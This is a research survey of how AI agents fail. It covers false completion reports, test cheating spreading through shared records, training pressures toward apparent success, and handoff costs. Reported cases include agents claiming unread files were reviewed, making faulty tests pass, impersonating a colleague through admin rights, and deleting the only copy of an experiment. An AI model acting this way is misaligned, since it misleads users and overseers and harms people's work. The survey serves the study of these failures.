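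The judges treated confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than conversations in which the agent said it couldn't help, regardless of the outcome. They therefore tended to catch a failure only when the agent admitted it. The closing message can't be the whole explanation, because removing it raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

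Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and short phrases and learn from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. One scored 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations ranked most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes using this classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's.

The classifier learns from actual outcomes rather than relying on a general impression of what a successful conversation sounds like, so it can learn that certain confident phrases are a bad sign in a particular setting. But like the judge, it doesn't check for the refund. Half of the conversations it flagged at that 10% rate were false alarms. Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in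 a confident style, the verdict changed in roughly 20 to 25% of cases for both classifiers and judges.

Advani also chose the examples of false success partly by the wording of the agent's last message, which could have made them too easy to classify. But a classifier trained without that message did almost as well, so earlier parts of the conversation contained signs of the failure.

Newer models can do better when they have the records and are told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra coding reports and the records of the work behind them. When simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, the model flagged 59.7% of them. A detector built on the same model, which compared each claim with the record and used a list of typical errors, caught 87.0% and raised a smaller share of false alarms. The two studies don't directly compare old and new judges, because one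 used customer-service conversations and the other used coding reports. But the large gain with the same model suggests that much of the weakness comes from how people set up the check.

### When others copy an accepted cheat

A wrongly accepted result can also set a bad example for others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

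Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Knowing the rule for acceptance also had an effect. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't told the rule.

Reversing an acceptance only partly undid the damage. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance than after it. Among agents that received a warning, 20% cheated when the record carried no verdict on the earlier cheat, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. Rejection did not fully prevent cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents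 that then saw them still cheated.

These numbers come mostly from one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The experiments also test more than completion. Testing ends when an automated check accepts the work, but teammates then build on that work, so the shared record is also a handoff. One result even suggests that a handoff can reduce cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, apparently because most of the context was lost.

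### Training as a possible cause

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt proposed an explanation for false reports. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the grader reads the final report but can't easily check the work, an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Over many rounds, training would then teach agents to look successful, which Greenblatt calls "apparent-success-seeking".

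The essay presents the idea as speculative and bases it mainly on Greenblatt's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long tasks that were hard to check. Greenblatt observed that an agent that had claimed to be finished would typically admit, when asked directly, that it hadn't followed all the instructions. The agent could evidently work out that something was missing, though this doesn't show that it meant to deceive anyone. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks.

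Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show in a controlled setting that rewards can have this effect. In one of their tasks, a model has to decide whether a short program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which is always rewarded without a check, even when the program is buggy.

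Suppose the bluff pays *b*, a valid counterexample pays *r*, and the model finds a valid one with probability *p* when it tries. An honest attempt then earns *p* × *r* on average, so honesty pays better when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

If the model succeeds 70% of the time and a valid counterexample scores 1 point, honest attempts average 0.7 points. That is more than a bluff that scores 0.6 but less than one that scores 0.8.

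This simple rule predicted the results fairly well. Across seven conditions, no training run above the threshold ended with a model that mostly bluffed. Below it, models generally learned to bluff unless their success rate rose quickly enough during training to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. But the reward for honest answers could be too high. At three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

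The models in these experiments were small, and every honest answer came with something a checker could confirm, whereas a report on a 240-file review includes no such proof. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) offers evidence from a much larger model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers took versions of o3 saved during its training and trained copies of them on invented documents. Some copies learned that graders reward finishing the task, and others learned that graders reward honesty. The researchers then gave all the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

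The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model therefore became far more sensitive during training to what it believed graders wanted. But these versions had no safety training, and breaking a promise is not the same as writing a false report.

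Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models nevertheless misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Either the remedy was too narrow or the problem also has another cause.

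As one alternative, Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to finish it, and the difference would appear only on tasks long enough that an agent might stop early. Graders that check reports more carefully would do little about this unless training also included harder tasks.

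None of these researchers has run the experiment needed to decide between these explanations. They would train two copies of a capable agent on the same long tasks, but the grader would compare the final report with the record of the work for only one copy. They would then count each copy's false reports on new tasks. Smyth and colleagues state that they did not test the training explanation, and Yang and colleagues call for training with feedback on individual claims.

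### Whether a false report causes the failure or hides it

In OverclaimBench, the fault nearly always came before the report. The agent left files unread, then wrote that it had read them. By the earliest-step rule, the fault originated in the reading. The false report was an escape point, where an honest agent would have warned the user.

The planted defects support this. Agents that admitted their gaps had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, when they should have missed fewer defects if false reports caused the misses. Their rate was high partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Whether agents reported a defect depended on whether they had read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the others.

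The agents missed 1,702 planted defects in total. About 58% of the misses came with a misleading report, 22% came with an admission that the review was incomplete, and 20% came from agents that had opened every file. Honest reports would have warned users about the first group, but the agents would still have missed those defects. Honest reports would not have helped with the last group, because those agents had no unopened files to disclose.

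Some faults do begin in the report itself. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that correctly created four new to-do files and then reported 14 pending items when there were 10. But most of the 339 claims overstated work that was unfinished or didn't function as promised, so an accurate report would still have left the user with something to fix.

False reports are also an imperfect measure of hidden failures. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a test in which agents reconcile six orders with delivery records. An agent that reconciles all six but gets two quantities wrong will overstate its accuracy, though it skipped nothing. An agent that removes an unresolved order from the list can write a report that is literally true. Someone who only compares the wording of reports with the facts would flag the first agent and might miss the second.

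The evidence is weakest on whether people stop checking. Nobody received the reports in OverclaimBench, Advani's customers were simulated, and the users behind the 339 claims had all noticed that something was wrong. People are known to forget a last step once they have reached their main goal, but forgetting a step in their own work is a different kind of mistake from believing an agent's report.

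## The case that most faults begin earlier, inside the work itself

A false report usually describes work that has already gone wrong, and a handoff often passes on a mistake that an agent made several steps earlier. On this view, most faults begin with a bad plan or a mistaken belief, and they show up or go unnoticed at handoffs and completion points. If so, clearer messages and more honest reports would do little to reduce the number of faults.

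Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's earlier decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. Someone who read only the messages or the end of the record would miss that decision and see only a misdirected question or an unfinished task.

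### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues had a model read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs on question-answering tasks. Those 88 comprised 29 from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialist agents, and 59 from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each question. For each run, the model identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure and recorded the phase in which it began.

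| Phase in which the fault began | Runs |
|---|---|
| Setting up the task | 13 |
| Planning | 24 |
| Carrying out steps | 34 |
| Interpreting results | 10 |
| Verifying | 9 |
| Recovering from problems | 4 |
| Terminating and handing off | 1 |

Of the 95 faults, 58 (61%) began during planning or execution. The table doesn't show handoffs separately, because agents can delegate work in several of the phases it lists. So Wang and colleagues also recorded what each fault corrupted first. In 11 runs it was the coordination state, which includes messages, delegation and handoff records. The table already includes these 11 faults, ten under setup and one under verification.

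Suppose all 11 count as handoff faults, and the eight other verification faults and the single termination fault count as completion faults. This is generous to completion, since agents also verify things in the middle of a run. The two groups together come to

11 + 8 + 1 = 20

which leaves 75 of the 95 faults, or 79%, that began elsewhere in the work.

The faults also began early. In the Who&When runs, the median fault began 18% of the way through, and the median gap between a fault's origin and the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up. Some agents passed a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, which then reported success.

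All ten handoff faults that began during setup came from CaptainAgent, whose manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so no agent worked on the real question. These were 17% of CaptainAgent's failures, while no Magentic-One failure began during setup. A design can therefore have a serious handoff problem even if handoffs cause few faults overall.

Handoffs also spread faults that began elsewhere. In the most common pattern, one agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. But Wang and colleagues judged that a better coordination protocol could have addressed the fault in only 18 runs, compared with 70 for an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored. Returning the agent to a saved state from just before the fault would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the fault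 because it lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. These judgments are based on the records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. In 32 of those runs, that evidence was already in the record when the fault began.

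Agents failed to use the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

When agents responded to a problem, they never fully removed the corrupted state. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, and agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded in 34 runs. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents ended up in a slightly different version of the same loop.

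Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, so these figures have no comparison group. Agents might ignore contradictory evidence just as often when they succeed. A reader who knows that a run failed may also notice warnings that would have looked unimportant at the time.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Visible error signals were about as common in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before they became unrecoverable. Agents also recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. The comparison is observational, and signals may be harder to interpret on harder tasks, but it suggests that ignoring evidence is more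 than a pattern people see in hindsight.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues also found, without looking for it, that many Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. The orchestrator crashed, and the harness printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, or 45%, and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness then supplied an answer. The original annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent.

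When the orchestrator crashes and the software still presents an answer, that is clearly a completion fault. About 16 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated ended this way. None of these endings was recorded as the origin of the failure, because the method records the earliest fault that contributed to it, and something else had gone wrong before the crash. **The rule for choosing an origin therefore favours early faults.** An orchestrator that hadn't crashed might have corrected the earlier mistake, but we can't tell from the records whether it would have.

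### How reliable the origin counts are

The annotator was a Claude model, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement with human annotators who followed the same instructions. They did compare the origins it marked with the "decisive" steps that people had already marked in the 88 Who&When runs. The two matched exactly in 40 runs, and the model's origin came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Perfect agreement would be surprising because the two labels are defined differently, but they were within one step of each other in only 45% of the long Magentic-One runs.

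Models that look for faults can easily pick a step that comes too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem "downstream contamination". In one run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents' later attempts to recover also went wrong. Those attempts can look more faulty than the click. Their method tries to correct for this, but it found the human-marked step in only 48% of the CaptainAgent runs and 34% of the Magentic-One runs it was tested on. If the annotator used by Wang and colleagues had the same tendency, the true origins would be even earlier than reported.

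A model can also find the faulty step without tracing how the error led to the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs in which other researchers had deliberately inserted an error. A simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty one every time, so a perfect score didn't require following the error through the run. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found only 20% of the naturally occurring failures, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied also failed naturally, and their annotator read each record in full, so this particular shortcut probably doesn't explain their results, though matching a human label still doesn't prove that a model has understood how a run failed.

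The tasks also limit the conclusions. All of them ran in sandboxes, and in 92 of the 95 runs no action affected a shared or outside system. The runs included no people who could approve an action or refuse a result. They also come from collections published in 2025, so the agents used models now well behind the best available.

### Early mistakes in other systems

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful check because it uses a different rule for assigning blame. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs in which human experts marked the step where failure became inevitable. When a verifier misses another agent's mistake that it was supposed to catch, the experts blame the verifier. Some escape points therefore count as decisive steps, which should shift blame to later in the run.

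Even so, the decisive steps were heavily concentrated early in the 91 runs from Magentic-One and the 44 from SWE-Agent, a system for fixing software. In the 85 runs from Captain-Agent, they were spread throughout. Chen and colleagues attribute this spread to Captain-Agent building its teams as it goes, which allows errors to enter while it plans, selects agents, coordinates them or calls tools.

SWE-Agent is a single agent, so its early failures can't come from handoffs between agents. Magentic-One's early failures are more ambiguous. Chen and colleagues link them to the orchestrator's planning and routing decisions. Routing determines which agent receives the work, so a poor choice of recipient could count as a handoff fault even if the message was perfect. The experts also found these steps hard to identify. Their initial agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and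 0 is what chance would produce.

Zhao and colleagues give more detail on the timing. A model drafted the labels for each failed run, and two people checked and finalised them. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half the runs had become unrecoverable by about step 12, meaning that the annotators saw no successful recovery after that point. In runs where a visible sign of failure appeared, it came at a median of about step 16.

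The median run had only one step in which to recover, even though those medians, 7 and 12, are five steps apart. Runs with far more time, including 239 that remained recoverable for over ten steps, raise the average.

In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it was committed to building a website in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository and found that it wasn't in one.

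False premises of this kind caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other type. Together with related mistakes, such as forgetting a stated requirement or misreading output, they made up 57.9%. In these cases, the information the agent needed was available. A lack of knowledge or ability explained 32.8%, and outside obstacles explained most of the rest. These were coding agents working through a terminal, so the study shows that ordinary work can produce many faults without a chain of agents, but not whether handoffs would have produced more.

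*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,518 runs. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. After that mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never detected the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong.

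This clustering makes a simple count of mistakes misleading. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but a model classified most of them as consequences of earlier errors. Errors in reasoning and planning were more likely to start a failure. The agreement with Zhao and colleagues isn't fully independent evidence, since 1,851 of the runs also came from Terminal-Bench.

### Re-sorting the MAST failure modes

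A well-known classification of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), seems to give handoffs a larger role. Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Six experts read about 150 records of multi-agent runs and drew up a list of 14 failure modes. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they largely agreed. A model applied the finished list to 1,642 runs from seven systems.

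MAST groups the failure modes into system design issues (44.2%), inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) and task verification (23.5%). The largest mode under inter-agent misalignment is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, rather than a handoff failure. System design issues include lost conversation history, which can be a handoff failure, and agents that don't recognise when to stop, which is a completion problem.

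The following table sorts the modes by the definitions of handoff and completion instead.

| Failure mode | MAST category | Share | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | Design | 2.8% | Handoff |
| Conversation reset | Misalignment | 2.2% | Handoff |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% | Handoff |
| Withholding information | Misalignment | 0.85% | Handoff |
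| Ignoring another agent's input | Misalignment | 1.9% | Handoff |
| Unaware of when to stop | Design | 12.4% | Completion |
| Premature termination | Verification | 6.2% | Completion |
| No or incomplete verification | Verification | 8.2% | Completion |
| Incorrect verification | Verification | 9.1% | Completion |
| Disobeying the task specification | Design | 11.8% | Other work |
| Disobeying the role specification | Design | 1.5% | Other work |
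| Repeating steps | Design | 15.7% | Other work |
| Drifting from the task | Misalignment | 7.4% | Other work |
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | Misalignment | 13.2% | Other work |

The sums are:

Handoff: 2.8 + 2.2 + 6.8 + 0.85 + 1.9 = 14.55%

Completion: 12.4 + 6.2 + 8.2 + 9.1 = 35.9%

Other work: 11.8 + 1.5 + 15.7 + 7.4 + 13.2 = 49.6%

The percentages add up to 100.05% because of rounding. On this count, handoff modes account for about 15% of the failures, less than half the share of stopping and verification modes. Both groups are smaller than the share of failures in the rest of the work.

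Several of these choices are debatable. Nearly half of the handoff share comes from failing to ask for clarification, which could also be classified as poor judgment by the receiving agent. Without that mode, the handoff share falls to 7.75%. Keeping it and adding drift from the task would raise the share to 21.95%. Wang and colleagues give some reason to add task drift. They applied the same labels to their 95 runs and found that nine of the 15 runs with task drift had begun with a corrupted description from the manager. The completion share is also uncertain, because an agent that doesn't know when to stop may waste time without ever presenting bad work as finished. Leaving out that mode lowers the share to 23.5%.

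A larger problem is that MAST mostly describes symptoms. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs, but the original fault was usually somewhere else. The underlying faults included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions.

The shares also describe labels. One run can have several, and some labels appear in runs that succeed. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev, which simulates a software company, and found incorrect verification in 20% of the successes and 25% of the failures. The 35.9% therefore doesn't measure how many runs fail because of completion faults or how likely a completion check is to fail.

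The trial fixes come closer to testing a cause. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told verifiers to look for task-specific problems. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A separate redesign raised it to 40.6% by letting work return for revision and ending the process only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied all reviews, or when the process reached a round limit.

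Both fixes changed who could declare something finished, so they suggest that better completion rules can rescue work that began badly. But the improvement from 25.0% to 40.6% is only five more tasks, 13 instead of eight, and could be partly luck. On HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark, the redesign raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

A second trial, on mathematics problems, had mixed results. Adding a verification section to the instructions raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain. Both changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly five points. Extra checking can evidently improve accuracy, but assigning it to another agent doesn't always help.

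### Where faults begin and where they could have been caught

Counts of where faults began support the view that most begin inside the work. Sun and colleagues showed that a bad handoff can create a fault after a correct review, but the runs that Wang and colleagues studied suggest that faults begin this way less often than with a bad decision or an invented fact. False reports also tend to come late. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable.

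Termination looks like a weaker spot when we count where errors leave the pipeline instead of where they begin. **Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, only one had a fault that began at termination, but 72 ended with a wrong output.** The other 23 ended with no answer to the task. Wrong outputs appear at the end partly by definition, since every wrong answer has to leave the pipeline somewhere. It matters more whether a check at the end could have caught them, and in 68 runs the record already contained evidence against the error. Agents may also hide that evidence behind a confident ending, as in the customer-service failures that Advani studied.

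Catching the faults earlier is difficult. Zhao and colleagues tested a separate model that monitored each run as it unfolded to detect whether it had become unrecoverable. The model flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable. Giving it the task's requirements raised the share of already unrecoverable runs it detected from 18.2% to 28.8%.

Checking the result at completion is easier than finding the original mistake, because the checker can use the whole record and only has to decide whether the result is acceptable. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, and even the best found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. The judges were better at deciding whether a run had failed, although each either raised too many false alarms or missed too many real failures.

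A final check can come too late. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its test, so the benchmark counted the run as solved. A more careful reviewer might have noticed the deletion at completion, but could not have recovered the data.

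## Whether handing work over loses more than it gains

An agent's mistakes tend to lead to further mistakes, so replacing it partway through a task could help. The new agent starts with a shorter record and may notice an error that its predecessor kept building on. But it lacks whatever information the handoff left out. A handoff makes a pipeline safer only if the fresh start prevents more errors than the missing information causes.

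Researchers have proved that an ideal agent can't gain from a handoff, yet others have completed a task of over a million steps by handing over after each step. The two results are compatible because the proofs assume that an agent can use a long record as effectively as a short one.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from a handoff

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that sees the whole record of a task with a chain of agents that pass on summaries. A summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the record it came from. If Y is the right answer, C the full record and M the summary, then

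I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

A single agent with the full record can always do at least as well as a chain in which one agent passes a summary to the next. Suppose an agent that reads only the summary gets the right answer 80% of the time. The agent with the full record could write the same summary, ignore everything else and reason as the other agent would have, so it would also be right 80% of the time. The rest of the record might help it do better.

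*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar result for any arrangement of agents that pass work forward without loops, including planners, critics and reviewers. No such arrangement can beat an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Extra agents can still help by bringing in new information, such as a database lookup or a test result. In the vendor example, an executor that queries the permission system adds information, but another reviewer that only rereads the planner's instructions does not.

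Ao and colleagues also work out exactly what a handoff costs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the sentence "approval to follow" is equally likely to come from two kinds of record. One kind makes it 90% likely that sending the file is allowed, and the other makes it 10% likely. An agent with the full record would judge correctly 90% of the time. An agent with only the sentence can't tell which kind of record it came from, so it can do no better than 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the loss is

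0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

A handoff loses nothing if the next agent would assign the same probabilities after reading the summary as after reading the full record, however short the summary is. Losses add up over a chain of handoffs, and later agents can't recover what was lost without new information.

Ao and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1 mini 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A single agent answered 90.7% correctly, a relay of three agents 43.5%, and a relay of five 22.5%, which is about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell so steeply because the later agents never saw the question and had only their predecessor's message. The form of the message also mattered, as the relay of three scored 75.2% when its agents passed on probabilities for the answers.

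Tran and Kiela's experiments are closer to ordinary use. They gave single agents and teams the same total allowance for reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. At the largest allowance, single agents averaged 42.6% across four models and two benchmarks. Chains in which a planner split the question into ordered steps averaged 38.7%, and teams that worked on separate parts in parallel averaged 39.9%. Three other designs, which gave several agents the whole question and then combined or compared their answers, scored between 42.0% and 42.3%. The loss was therefore mostly in the designs that divided the question, as one would expect if the handoffs were responsible. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

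The proofs describe the best possible use of a record, so applying them to agents assumes what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". They tested what happens when this assumption fails by replacing some of the words in one model's context with random ones. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the words, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the gap but did not put the chain ahead. Real agents rarely receive text that is 70% random words, so the experiment shows that a chain can do better, but not when that would happen in an ordinary task.

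### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues handed over as often as possible. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575

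moves. The system treated each move as a separate task for fresh agents. Several of them proposed a move, and the system accepted a proposal once it was far enough ahead in the vote. It also discarded suspect outputs before counting them.

The system got every move right. Even an agent that averaged one mistake per million moves would have had a 35% chance of doing so.

This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the handoffs lost nothing that mattered. Each one passed on the full position of the disks, and the right move doesn't depend on how earlier agents reached that position. The vendor example has no description that is both short and complete. Whether the executor may send the file depends on a policy, on who has approved what, and on whether anyone has since withdrawn approval. The planner has to decide which of these to mention.

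The result also doesn't show what splitting the work would have achieved without voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) credits both splitting, which kept each step small, and voting, which checked each step. Voting works poorly when agents make the same mistake, and Meyerson and colleagues found that a few moves took notably more rounds of voting than the rest.

### When a fresh start pays for the handoff

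Anchan and Sen, in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use one model to describe how long contexts and handoffs each add to the risk of failure. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time and succeeds only if it gets every transaction right. They measure risk in log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success, which can be added up from one step to the next. For small risks, log-loss is almost the same as the chance of failure, so a log-loss of 0.01 means a failure rate of about 1%.

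The example uses these figures, which Anchan and Sen chose as plausible illustrations:

- The log-loss of each transaction is 0.002 + 0.000005 × the number of tokens in the agent's context.
- The description of the task takes 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400.
- A summary for the next agent takes 300 tokens.
- Each handoff adds a log-loss of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of ruining the task.

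If one agent does everything, its context at transaction *t* is 1,000 + 400*t* tokens, so its log-loss on that transaction is 0.007 + 0.002*t*. Over *L* transactions, this adds up to

0.001*L*² + 0.008*L*

Now suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. The first agent has 1,400 tokens in its context and a log-loss of 0.009. Each later agent has 1,000 + 300 + 400 = 1,700 tokens and a log-loss of 0.0105, and the handoff brings this to 0.0305. The total for the chain is

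0.009 + 0.0305(*L* − 1)

The single agent's total minus the chain's total is

0.001(*L* − 1)(*L* − 21.5)

which is negative for ledgers of 2 to 21 transactions and positive from 22 onward. A single agent is therefore better for up to 21 transactions, and a chain is better from 22. The single agent starts to do worse on individual transactions much earlier, at the twelfth, but the chain needs another ten to make up for its early handoffs.

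Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, however. When the ledger is long, Anchan and Sen's formula for the best number of transactions per agent gives

√(2 × 0.02 / (0.000005 × 400)) = √20 ≈ 4.5

With the same figures but five transactions per agent, splitting becomes worthwhile from the eighth transaction instead of the twenty-second. The table shows each design's chance of getting the whole ledger right.

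| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

**On these figures, a long task needs some handoffs, but far fewer than one per step.** If longer contexts did no harm, every handoff would bring a loss and no gain, as in the proofs. If each handoff still brought a loss of 0.02, a million of them would leave practically no chance of success, which is why Meyerson and colleagues had to hand over the complete position.

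In the model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own summary has the same drawbacks and gets the same fresh start as a new agent would. The number of agents therefore matters less than how often the context is cleared and what is carried over.

### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then ran the task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Some transactions were releases or reversals that identified an earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent needed to know the earlier amount to process them. One system used a single agent throughout, and the other switched to a new agent every five transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers of each length. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right.

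| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent did badly because its error rate rose with the length of its context, from 2.7% of transactions below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. It also reread its growing record at every step, so at 100 transactions it read about two million tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the chain. The chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions, and about the same number at 100.

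Anchan and Sen calculated from the measured error rates that splitting the work should start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledgers they tested had 20, so they did not look for a length at which the single agent would do better. They also settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete, which makes the close match between calculated and observed success rates less impressive.

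The test also provides little evidence about how much is lost in a handoff. The estimated log-loss per handoff was 0.036, but the data were compatible with anything from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true loss could have been zero. A small loss was likely because the handoff note had to include the current balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. Releases and reversals never reached back further than that, so a correctly written note contained everything the next agent could need, whereas a planner in an office seldom knows in advance which facts will matter.

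Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues that tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on working through investors' transactions hidden in long price tables. A system designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor and ordinary software to coordinate them, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Automatically designed multi-agent systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task and cost two to five times as much. Delegation also helped agents in OverclaimBench get through more of their files. In both cases, the work split naturally into largely independent parts.

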